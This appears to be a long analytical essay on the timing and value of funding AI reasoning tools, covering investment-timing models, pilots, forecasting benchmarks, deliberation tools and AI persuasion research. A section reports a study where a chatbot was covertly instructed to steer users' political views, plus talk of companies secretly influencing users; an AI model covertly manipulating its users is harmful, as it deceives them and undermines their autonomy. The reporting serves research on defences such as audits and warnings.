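*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) derives a formula for when to invest if benefits and costs both drift unpredictably. McDonald and Siegel found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are worth twice the cost. Their original example, in a working paper (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), was a canal through the Everglades. A government can postpone the canal and still dig it later, but it can't restore the park after digging.

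Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Lapeyre and Quinet give one of its main results, for a project whose cost stays constant while its yearly benefits grow at an average rate μ and fluctuate with standard deviation σ. The firm should invest once the first year's benefits, divided by the cost, reach

$$r^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\left(j - \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2 + 2j\sigma^2} - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

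where j is the discount rate. Without any uncertainty, r* is simply j. With j at 5%, μ at 2% and σ at 20%, it rises to 7.3%. A $2 million project would then need first-year benefits of $146,000 instead of $100,000.

The foundation expects $1 million, so ordinary fluctuations in usage are no reason to hold back. A bigger worry is that a large AI company might launch an equally good claim checker for free, which would make the foundation's service pointless.

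Suppose the foundation can build now or decide in a year, and there is a 25% chance of such a launch at the end of that year. Waiting avoids a 25% chance of wasting $2 million, which is worth $500,000. In the other 75% of cases, the foundation builds a year later and saves the $360,000 predicted by the central cost forecast, which adds $270,000. The total of $770,000 is less than the $1 million that users would miss, so the foundation should build now. If the chance of a launch is 50%, waiting saves $1.18 million and is the better choice. The two options are equally good when the chance is about 39%.

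McDonald and Siegel seem to reach the opposite conclusion, because in their model a higher risk that the opportunity will suddenly become worthless is a reason to invest sooner. But they hold constant the finished project's value on the day it opens, so the added risk affects only people who are still waiting. In the foundation's case, the company's launch would also wipe out the value of a checker the foundation had already built.

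Rising demand can be a reason to wait. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) models a firm that can invest in today's technology or wait for a better one, which competing developers are racing to supply. When market conditions reach a new high, the firm shouldn't immediately buy the old technology, because a developer may release the new one at that moment. Similarly, a funder who sees a surge of interest in fact checking before an election should consider that AI companies can see it too and might respond by releasing better tools.

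### Deploy, pilot or wait

A foundation that waits a year will learn how good the new models are, but it has to try the service with real people to learn whether newsrooms trust its verdicts and how often its editors disagree. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) therefore compares deploying the full system, running a small pilot and waiting.

Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software. He discloses that he may own investments affected by the paper's subject. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative.

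The model has two periods. In each, a working tool produces a surplus of A × k × m, where A is the importance of the task, k is the organisation's skill and m is the quality of the AI available. (This k is not the rate of price decline.) Today's values are k₀ and m₀. Next period's AI quality, M, is uncertain. Deploying the tool costs I, which the organisation can't recover.

An organisation that deploys now gets a surplus in both periods and gains skill d from operating the tool. But its tool captures only a fraction ρ of the improvement in AI, unless the organisation pays to rebuild it. This fraction is the tool's modularity. A pilot costs p, produces no surplus in the first period and adds skill ℓ. An organisation that pilots or waits sees M before it decides whether to deploy. With δ as the discount factor, the three choices are worth

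$$D = Ak_0m_0 - I + \delta A(k_0+d)\left[m_0 + \rho(E[M]-m_0)\right]$$

$$P = -p + \delta E\left[\max(A(k_0+\ell)M - I,\ 0)\right]$$

$$W = \delta E\left[\max(Ak_0M - I,\ 0)\right]$$

for deploying, piloting and waiting.

In a simple case, A, k₀, m₀ and δ are all 1. M is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3, so its expected value is 2.25. Deployment costs 1.2 and adds 0.2 to the organisation's skill. The pilot costs 0.2 and adds 0.3. Modularity is 0.3.

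| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 1.2 × 1.375 = 1.65 | 1.45 |
| Pilot, then deploy | −0.2 | 1.3 × 2.25 − 1.2 = 1.725 | 1.525 |
| Wait, then deploy | 0 | 2.25 − 1.2 = 1.05 | 1.05 |

The pilot wins narrowly. The 1.375 in the first row is today's quality of 1 plus 30% of the average improvement of 1.25. If the tool could take up more of the improvement, deploying would become more attractive while the other two choices stayed the same. The break-even modularity is

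$$\rho^* = \frac{1.525 - 1}{1.5} = 0.35$$

where 1 is the value of deploying with no modularity at all, and 1.5 is how much full modularity would add. Above 0.35, the organisation should deploy immediately.

Tewari's own examples show much larger swings. In one, the pilot is worth 0.117 and deployment loses 0.098 when modularity is 0.2. Raising modularity to 0.8 makes deployment worth 0.358, more than three times as much as the pilot.

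Better prospects for AI can also be a reason to delay full deployment, an effect Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. In the simple case, if both possible values of M rise by 0.1, the value of waiting rises by 0.1 and the value of the pilot rises by 0.13. The value of full deployment rises by only 0.036 because the installed tool doesn't benefit from most of the improvement.

The option not to deploy adds no value in the simple case, because deploying is worthwhile whether M turns out to be 1.5 or 3. If the possible values were instead 1 and 3.5, which have the same average, an organisation that waited would decline to deploy when M was 1, and the value of waiting would rise from 1.05 to 1.15. The value of deployment would stay at 1.45. The pilot's value would not change either, staying at 1.525, because the extra skill makes deploying worthwhile even when M is 1.

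The case for the pilot depends on the questionable assumption that a small trial teaches the organisation more than running the full service does. If both added 0.2, the pilot would be worth 1.3 and deploying now would be the better choice. Tewari acknowledges that full deployment may teach more, since it exposes the organisation to real working conditions.

On the other hand, the model leaves out some of the value of a pilot. It assumes the amount of learning is known in advance, but a real pilot may show that nobody wants the tool. It also assumes deployment costs the same in both periods. If that cost fell by 18%, as the foundation's total cost does in the central one-year forecast, the pilot would be worth 1.741 and the break-even modularity would rise to 0.49.

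A builder can roughly estimate a tool's modularity by switching its base model. Suppose a claim checker agrees with senior editors on 70% of test claims. After a simple switch to a new model it agrees on 76%, and after a full rebuild around that model, 80%. The switch captured 6 of the 10 points gained by the rebuild, so modularity is about 0.6. Forecasting bots probably have high modularity, since simple bots on the newest models finished near the top of Metaculus's tournaments. A tool with dozens of prompts tuned to one model would probably have low modularity.

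Modular software that works with any base model costs more to design and may run more slowly, although the calculation leaves this out. Tewari recommends that pilots concentrate on questions whose answers will still apply after the current base model is replaced. For the claim checker, these include whether archive owners will grant access and what editors count as "misleading". He also recommends deciding in advance which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the project, because a pilot without such a rule can go on indefinitely.

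### Rivals, deadlines and benefits without a price

None of these calculations includes rivals who respond to the builder's choice. Tewari subtracts a penalty from the value of piloting or waiting as a rough adjustment for customers or data that a competitor gets first. In the simple case, a penalty of just over 0.075 is enough to make immediate deployment the best choice. In Pindyck's example of a market with room for only one firm, waiting can mean losing the whole opportunity.

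A charity should think about rivals differently, because if a company launches an equally good free service, the charity's users get the help they need and the charity keeps its money. The charity has a reason to hurry only if the rival's service would be worse or less trustworthy.

Deadlines are also missing. McDonald and Siegel leave out opportunities that end on a known date because these usually have no simple formula. The flow-of-benefits rule assumes b is the same every month, but a claim checker may provide half of its annual benefit in the few weeks before an election. A nine-month delay could then forfeit much more than three quarters of a year's benefits, or much less, depending on when it starts.

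The hardest number to find is b. Lapeyre and Quinet note that the benefits of public investments come mainly from things without a readily available price, such as better health or saved time. A more accurate public debate is even harder to price. A company can avoid the problem by counting only its revenue, but it will then wait too long from society's point of view. Suppose the whole $2 million cost falls fivefold a year and a company could collect only $400,000 of the $1 million yearly benefit. The company would wait about 15 months, while a foundation that counts the full benefit would wait about nine.

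However, the foundation only needs to decide whether b is above or below the break-even point, which is $565,000 a year in the central forecast. Spread over a million claims, that is 57 cents per claim after running costs, or 67 cents with interest at 5%.

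## Estimate how many months an early start would gain

The break-even test credits the foundation with everything its checker does for users. That is fair only for the period before someone else would have offered an equally good checker. If the foundation launches in January and a company would have launched an equally good one in March anyway, users gain two months, however many years the foundation's service runs. This gain is the speed-up, which is how much sooner a tool exists because someone invested early.

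Nobody knows when others would launch, so it helps to list several possible dates and give each a probability. Suppose the foundation can launch in 12 months. It estimates a 50% chance that a company will offer an equal service in month 9, a 30% chance that this will happen in month 18, and a 20% chance that it won't happen until month 48. The speed-up is zero in the first case, 6 months in the second and 36 in the third, for a weighted average of 9 months. Four fifths of that average comes from the 20% chance that everyone else neglects the tool until month 48. The foundation should therefore think hardest about how likely that neglect is, and much less about whether a company would launch in month 9 or month 11.

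### Four ways the gain shrinks

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why it is hard to speed up an application by much, or for long. One reason is that companies also look for profitable tools, and may have taken the best opportunities before a charity starts work.

Second, a new project can displace someone else's. Suppose a university team would have built a claim checker by month 24 if companies had ignored the idea, but drops its plan after reading the foundation's announcement. Where companies ignore the idea, the foundation then gets the tool to users only 12 months sooner, instead of 36, and the average speed-up falls from 9 months to about 4. This loss is easy to miss because the university's tool is never built.

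Third, automation can make early work very easy to repeat. If engineers spend six months on software that AI agents could write in a weekend a year later, a team that waited could use those agents to catch up in that weekend.

Finally, new base models can make the work irrelevant, either because it doesn't fit them or because they can do the task without it. Forethought's example is machine translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of tools obsolete. Engineers had spent years on grammar rules and tables of matching phrases. The new systems used neither, although they learned from the same collections of translated text.

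Forethought accepts all four problems but doesn't think they rule out a useful gain. The market may take a year or two to catch up. Builders can choose tools that companies have little reason to make, or work that AI will be slow to take over because it needs human input. A good demonstration may also attract other builders rather than displace them. To avoid obsolescence, Forethought recommends aiming for near-term gains and preferring general work, such as good datasets, to scaffolding for one model.

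These replies help a funder choose between projects, but they don't show that any given project will gain time. The foundation's checker does fairly well on automation, since more than half of its budget pays for people and permissions. It does less well on competition, because a company could decide to build a checker at any time.

Forethought suggests that an early start would gain only weeks or a few months for tools that are obviously profitable or in fashion, but many months or even years for tools that earn little, are harder to imagine or face some other obstacle. It finds gains of decades hard to imagine. These are informed guesses that don't rest on a count of past cases, so it is worth testing them against existing tools.

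### Forecasting tools lead plain models by six to nine months

The best data come from forecasting, because Metaculus enters plain bots in its own tournaments. Each bot gathers news, gives a base model a prompt of about 30 lines, makes five forecasts and submits a combined answer. The performance gap between these bots and specialised ones roughly measures how much purpose-built scaffolding adds.

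In autumn 2025, Metaculus found that the five best specialised bots beat the plain version by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so it estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of base-model progress. The full range is five and a half to twelve months. These were the five best of several dozen entries, so a funder who picks a team in advance should expect a smaller gain.

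That lead is fairly new. A plain bot won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second of 96 in the next quarter. The best plain bot then placed 14th of 134 in the autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Both ranks are just outside the top tenth of the field, so by this measure the advantage of scaffolding appeared during 2025 and then held steady, although Metaculus concludes that scaffolding keeps improving.

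Some of the advantage also came from newer models. Builders could change their base model during the spring season, while Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged. Of the ten best-placed builders who answered its survey, nine used GPT-5.4, but the best plain bot ran on GPT-5.1. Metaculus tested how 33 features of the bots correlated with their scores. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation (0.42), ahead of hours of development (0.32), but none of the correlations was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

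Whether a lead lasts depends on the tool's modularity, ρ. If scaffolding adds g points and plain models improve by v points a month, plain models catch up after

$$\text{months of lead} = \frac{g}{v(1-\rho)}$$

If the tool's lead (g) is 8 points and models improve by 0.9 points a month (v), a tool that gains nothing from newer models keeps its lead for about nine months. With a modularity of 0.6, meaning the tool gains 60% of each improvement, the lead lasts about 22 months. A tool that gains all of each improvement never loses its lead. The formula assumes that newer models need the scaffolding as much as older ones did. A model that learns to plan its own searches would need it less, which would shrink g as well.

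Two teams with very different methods tied for second place on ForecastBench in January 2026, behind human superforecasters (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). The start-up Cassi built a pipeline that broke each question into smaller ones, searched for evidence, filtered it and combined forecasts from two models. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and the model's standard search and coding tools, then averaged eight answers. Both did better than the benchmark's own plain runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

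By July, Cassi had the top AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish that system, or the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, from superforecasters. Cassi had kept roughly the same architecture since January while refining how it gathered and combined evidence, so its design had not become obsolete in those six months. But xAI and Google DeepMind, which train base models, had produced forecasters of about the same quality.

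One of Cassi's gains may not carry over to questions that have no prediction market, such as a town council's question about whether a new bus lane will reduce traffic. When a question came from a prediction market, the system compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered if they were far apart. According to Bastani and colleagues, this improved its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) by nearly 0.01. The best models had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, so the comparison with the market price gained about as much as eight months of progress.

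Critics think this problem affects much of the benchmark. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the market price they had received, and that none beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also argues that top systems may be repackaging market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the criticism is fair for the questions that come from markets. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots, so its tournaments are the better guide to independent forecasting.

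More recently, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised forecasters. This doesn't prove that the lead has shrunk from nine months, because Alexander gives an overall impression, while Metaculus measured a score. Several people in the field had told him in July that nine months was too low.

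Specialised training can also make a capability cheaper sooner. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a small forecasting model that the start-up Mantic trained with Thinking Machines, an AI company. In the companies' own test, the model was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting and cost one-fifteenth as much per forecast. If prices for a given ability fall between fivefold and tenfold a year, a buyer would have to wait 14 to 20 months for the same saving. That saving could decide whether a tool that needs a million forecasts is affordable, but it matters very little to someone who needs ten.

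A charity that funded one more forecasting bot today would probably gain a few weeks at most. The six-to-nine-month lead over plain models is that of the whole specialised industry. Several companies already sell such tools, and hobbyists made most of the top ten bots in the spring tournament.

### The Habermas Machine and later general models

Deliberation tools have no comparable ranking, but one has had a large scientific test. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help small groups find statements on political questions that their members can broadly accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024.

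Each member of the group first writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

The studies' 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. A 56% preference is modest, though, and the machine doesn't do other parts of a mediator's job, such as checking facts or keeping a discussion on topic.

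The machine needed a lot of custom training. Its developers started from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and trained it further on people's judgements of earlier statements. This clearly helped at the time. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues found that more than 70% of the time, people preferred the trained system's statements to those of models that had only received a prompt.

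By the time the *Science* paper appeared, Chinchilla was more than two years old and general models had become far stronger. Google DeepMind has released code that runs the procedure, originally designed around Chinchilla, by prompting a general model without the custom training. This version may not match the original results, though. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2022 comparison with a current model and having people choose between statements without knowing which system wrote them.

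A current model would probably do well with prompting alone. The prompted models in 2022 had little training in following instructions, and companies now give every general model a great deal of it. GPT-4, which could write a competent summary of opposing views, came out in March 2023, months after the 2022 study. A city that paid to train its own mediator in 2022 might therefore have gained less than a year's head start, and a city that paid for the same training now would probably gain almost nothing.

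More ambitious deliberation tools face other obstacles. In a podcast about *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob imagines AI delegates that would negotiate on behalf of each party. Better base models will make the delegates more capable, but the parties must also trust them with secrets. An early project could gain more time by working on that trust than by training a model.

### Why companies might not build enough reasoning tools

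The case for a long speed-up depends on companies not building these tools soon themselves. One reason they might not is that much of the benefit goes to people who never pay. A claim checker that stops a false rumour about a vaccine helps neighbours who have never heard of the service, and its owner can't charge them.

Vaintrob makes this argument about protection against existential risk, which companies and governments underfund because it benefits everyone. The podcast's host was sceptical when she applied it to cybersecurity, because AI companies have strong reasons to spend heavily on protecting themselves. She replied that governments clearly spend too little. Their disagreement suggests a useful test: who loses money when the tool is missing? A company bears much of the loss when its secrets are stolen, but nobody who might build a claim checker loses anything when a voter believes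 a false claim.

Buyers also find it hard to judge quality. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November wouldn't guess whether today's systems beat the average smart person at conditional questions. Customers can't easily check the forecasts themselves, because the condition often never comes true. If buyers can't tell a good forecast from one that only sounds plausible, a company has less reason to pay for testing that would improve its forecasts.

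The third problem is that holding people's attention often pays better than informing them. A website that sells advertising earns more when readers stay and argue than when a checker settles the matter in 20 seconds. Companies that sell subscriptions worry instead about upsetting customers. Astral Codex Ten notes that customers react strongly to any sign of political bias, and that most AI companies have responded by trying to stay neutral. Such a company may be reluctant to give blunt verdicts on the political claims where people most need them.

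However, AI companies already sell much of what the foundation wants to build. General assistants can search the web and write a report with sources, and anyone can ask them whether a politician's claim is true. Companies have an even stronger commercial motive to build forecasting tools. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Traders like to keep good forecasts to themselves, but ordinary customers can buy them too, as with the $8 forecast about colds.

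The counterargument is convincing for general research and forecasting. It is weaker for independent tests of accuracy, for languages with few speakers and local politics, and for mediation between groups that wouldn't accept a tool chosen by the other side. In each of these cases, the people who would benefit are few, poor or unable to agree on who should pay.

The foundation can use this to compare versions of its project. The chances below are invented, and each version would again take 12 months to launch.

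| Project | Others launch first | Others launch 6 months later | Others launch 36 months later | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another general forecasting bot | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.3 months |
| A website for checking any claim | 75% | 15% | 10% | 4.5 months |
| A checker for local politics with published accuracy tests | 30% | 30% | 40% | 16.2 months |

The local checker would probably have fewer users than the general one, so the longer speed-up doesn't settle which is the better project.

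A tool can also exist for years before many people use it. Vaintrob worries about this for forecasting and negotiation tools. She suggests building for particular decision-makers who want help, or improving systems people already use, for instance with a benchmark that measures how much better informed people are after talking to an AI. If newsrooms would take two years to adopt any checker, the foundation might gain more by starting to talk with them early than by finishing the software early.

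### A checklist for estimating the speed-up

1. Describe the result precisely. "AI fact checking" already exists, but "a checker that agrees with senior editors on 85% of local claims and that ten newsrooms use" may not.
2. List everyone who might produce that result, including AI companies, start-ups, universities and volunteers. Do this before announcing the project, and ask the likeliest ones what they would do if it went ahead.
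3. Give the newest base model a simple prompt and test it on the same material as the specialised tool. If the tool gets 76% right and the plain model 70%, and a plain model from six months ago got 66%, then plain models are gaining two thirds of a point a month and the tool is nine months ahead.
4. Repeat the model-switching test for modularity. A lead that disappears after the switch came from tuning to one model and probably won't last.
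5. Estimate separately when the software would be ready and when people would use it. Finishing software three months early gains nothing if a licence or a procurement rule holds up the launch for six.
6. Write down a few possible dates for the same result without the project, with a probability for each. Work out the gain in each case, count it as zero if others would be first, and take the average.

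The speed-up is probably near zero if any of these is true:

- A plain model with a short prompt does about as well as the tool.
- Several funded companies already sell the same thing to the same users.
- The work consists mainly of prompts for one model, and its successor will arrive before the launch.
- Another capable team would do the work if this one didn't.
- The project speeds up a step that wasn't causing the delay.

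## Judge what those months are worth

Suppose the foundation gains 4.5 months with its general claim-checking website. If the service is worth $1 million a year, the gain is worth $375,000. But that sum treats every month alike. People who favour an early start think a few months can matter far more than the rest, because a tool might arrive just in time for a decision that nobody can reverse. A fuller estimate is

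$$\text{value of the speed-up} = bg + p_w\,p_c\,G$$

where b is the yearly benefit and g is the speed-up in years. An important decision falls within the months gained with probability p_w, the tool changes that decision with probability p_c, and the change is worth G.

If the decision is equally likely to come in any of the 48 months after launch, it has a 9% chance of falling within the 4.5 extra months. For a city choosing a hospital site, G might be $5 million and p_c 10%, so the second term adds only $47,000. For a national decision with $1 billion at stake, even a 1% chance of changing the outcome adds $940,000, more than twice the everyday benefit. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on very large stakes multiplied by small probabilities that nobody has measured.

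### Getting protection in place before the danger

Forethought's main reason to think small gains could matter is that protection might come before the danger, but it has others. When AI is improving quickly, a tool that keeps up with the newest models may do things that a tool a few months behind can't. Scaffolding that the next model will make obsolete may still be worth paying for if it helps during a critical period, or if people use it to produce data that lasts.

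Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk, or slowing down those that increase it, so that the safer ones come first. Forethought prefers speeding up, since anyone can build a useful tool without global agreement. Slowing a technology down is harder because when one investor drops a risky product, another can pick it up. But anyone can also speed up a harmful tool without global agreement.

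Suppose the protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months before the danger to 24 months after it. Speeding it up by six months then has a one in eight chance of changing which comes first, because it does so only if the protection would otherwise have been less than six months late.

But the speed-up also helps when the protection still comes second. In this example, it cuts the average unprotected period from 6 months to 3.4, and only a seventh of that improvement comes from cases where the order changes. Reversing the order is crucial only if the damage happens all at once, as it might with a stolen weapon design. If the damage builds up gradually, as with false rumours, every month of earlier protection helps.

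### Is AI persuasion already ahead of claim checking?

AI persuasion is a good test of the ordering argument, because claim checkers are supposed to protect people from being misled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

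| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid research time. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which may have been chance.

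The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached group.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims they received barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

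In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Automated checking was available at the same time as the persuasion, although these results seem to show that the harmful capability came first. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy with an automated system that picked out the claims in each message and checked them by searching the web. Both capabilities were probably available together because they rely on the same general models. According to *Althea* (2026), which tests an AI claim checker, people already report using chatbots to check things they have read.

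The participants had no checker in front of them during the conversation. An early project would probably gain more time by providing one than by improving the checking itself. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so checking them all at the example service's price of 20 cents a claim would cost about $7.40 per conversation. If prices fell fivefold in a year, the same checking would then cost $1.48, so a funder might sensibly start with a sample.

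A checker that looks only for falsehoods would also miss one-sided selections of true statements. An AI could persuade people with these, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

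#### What happens when the persuasion is hidden

A company that wants to influence its users first has to get them talking about the right subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters using a specially built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

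The hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect of the hidden persuasion was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the conversation was about 21 points.

The difference is partly because there was rarely an opening for the chatbot to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. The participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their opinions changed no more. A passing remark is probably also much less persuasive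 than a sustained argument.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more users.

Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, so hidden persuasion might do even less on abortion or immigration. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election.

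This is fairly reassuring about chatbots that people use for recipes and homework, but less so about political campaigns that use AI to text voters, because those conversations are about politics from the start.

#### Cheaper defences

Hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect it by giving chatbots the same prompts over time. The prompts cost little to write, but an auditor needs a chatbot's earlier answers to show that it has changed. Recording those answers is one of the few jobs that can't be left until later, because the company may have withdrawn the old version by then.

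Warnings are even cheaper. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short paragraph before they talked to an AI that was trying to change their political views. The warning was that developers or users can prompt AI systems to persuade, and that the systems may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%, without noticeably lowering trust in AI generally.

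Warnings might do harm if they also made people ignore good evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tests why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, gives some reason for hope. The AI was much less effective without facts and reasoned argument. Telling people in advance that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, although the data don't rule out a moderate one. So a warning may weaken political persuasion more than a well-supported correction. But the two experiments used different warnings and topics, so someone would have to test political persuasion and corrections on the same people to find out.

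The foundation should therefore compare its checker with a free one-paragraph warning, as well as with doing nothing. If a warning already removes half of the harm, each month of earlier checking can prevent at most the other half. But a warning works only where someone displays it, and a company that was secretly influencing its users would not want to.

### Why some work is worth more if it comes later

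Toby Ord analysed the timing of work on existential risk in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for delaying such work was nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what will help. A researcher who spends ten years on one danger may find that a different one mattered more, that others would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made it easy.

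Ord also described four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- Course setting means working out what to aim for. The longer a group goes in the wrong direction, the more effort it wastes.
- Self-improvement means gaining skills or efficiency that last. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by raising money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might well produce a hundred later hours of work.
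- Serial depth means that some steps have to wait for others, as the tenth floor of a skyscraper has to wait for the ninth. Ord was least sure how much this one mattered.

He thought that doing specific research immediately instead of later could plausibly make it worth less than a tenth as much, while doing work on growth or direction immediately could make it worth ten times as much. These were rough guesses, and he assumed human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Over two or three years, growth has much less time to compound.

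The distinction still helps with the foundation's budget. Nearsightedness is a serious risk for prompts written for today's best model. Finding out what newsrooms want is course setting, and training editors to work with AI is self-improvement. Winning a newsroom's trust has serial depth, because it won't rely on the checker until it has seen months of good results. Ord made an exception for early research that shows people which direction to take, and a pilot fits that description well.

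### The debate over leaving questions to later AI

Some AI strategy researchers take the case for delay further. They expect AI to make the world's capacity for strategic research 100 times larger, perhaps in about five years, with a range of 18 months to 15 years. They think people should usually postpone any work that can safely wait until then, such as most work on how to divide up outer space or on the legal rights of superintelligent AI systems. They would still do a brief first analysis of such questions in case AI never provides the expected help.

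These researchers would keep working on decisions that people have to make before the help arrives. They also want early work on society's ability to understand events, because that ability affects how well people handle everything afterwards. Collective reasoning tools are therefore largely an exception to their advice. But the exception covers the general goal and doesn't justify every tool, so a foundation could agree with it and still wait to build a particular piece of software.

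A critic of this view accepted that the prospect of later help matters, but argued that it should only reduce the value of early work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing. If each doubling of effort is equally useful, a day's work is worth less than 1% as much in the first case as in the second. Its expected value is

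$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 1\% \approx 50\%$$

of what it would have been without any prospect of help. If the chance of help is 90%, the value falls to about 11%, or roughly a tenth.

A factor of two is often too small to change which project is best. Someone who knows local newspapers unusually well might do ten times as much good there as on a more urgent problem they know nothing about. Halving that advantage would still leave them doing five times as much good by working on newspapers.

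Under the same assumption about effort, a funder should split a budget between equally important projects in proportion to the chance that people will still need each one. If the funder has $300,000 for two such projects, and one is certain to be needed while the other has a 50% chance of becoming redundant, the first should get $200,000 and the second $100,000. If the second project's chance of redundancy were 90%, it should still get about $27,000.

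The defenders of postponement accepted the arithmetic but argued that a simple discount might be misleading. Early work matters only in futures where AI help doesn't arrive in time, so people should plan for those futures specifically, and their work might have more or less influence there than on average. They might also be able to make the help arrive sooner, which could be worth more than answering the question themselves.

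Second, they thought the chance of later help could exceed 90% for some questions. Someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would think much harder about space travel before anyone reached the moon. The critic still doubted that many questions would pass 90%, because AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy, companies might keep the best systems to themselves, or people might need an answer early in order to build support for it.

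These doubts are reasonable, and the last one applies strongly to tools that depend on public trust. Running a service also differs from answering a question. If AI solves a problem in 2029, an answer from 2027 that nobody has used yet is worth almost nothing. But voters helped by a claim checker in 2027 have still benefited, even if a better checker arrives in 2029. The discount for redundancy should therefore apply only to the benefits expected after the replacement arrives.

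### How the answer depends on AI timelines

How much an early start is worth also depends on when the most important decisions will come. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, now expects them very soon. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

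Ord expects a longer wait. His *Broad Timelines* gave a median date in 2026 of 2038 for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. In July, he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he couldn't rule out such systems within nine months, but didn't think it likely. The two forecasts describe somewhat different events, so they disagree by less than the dates suggest.

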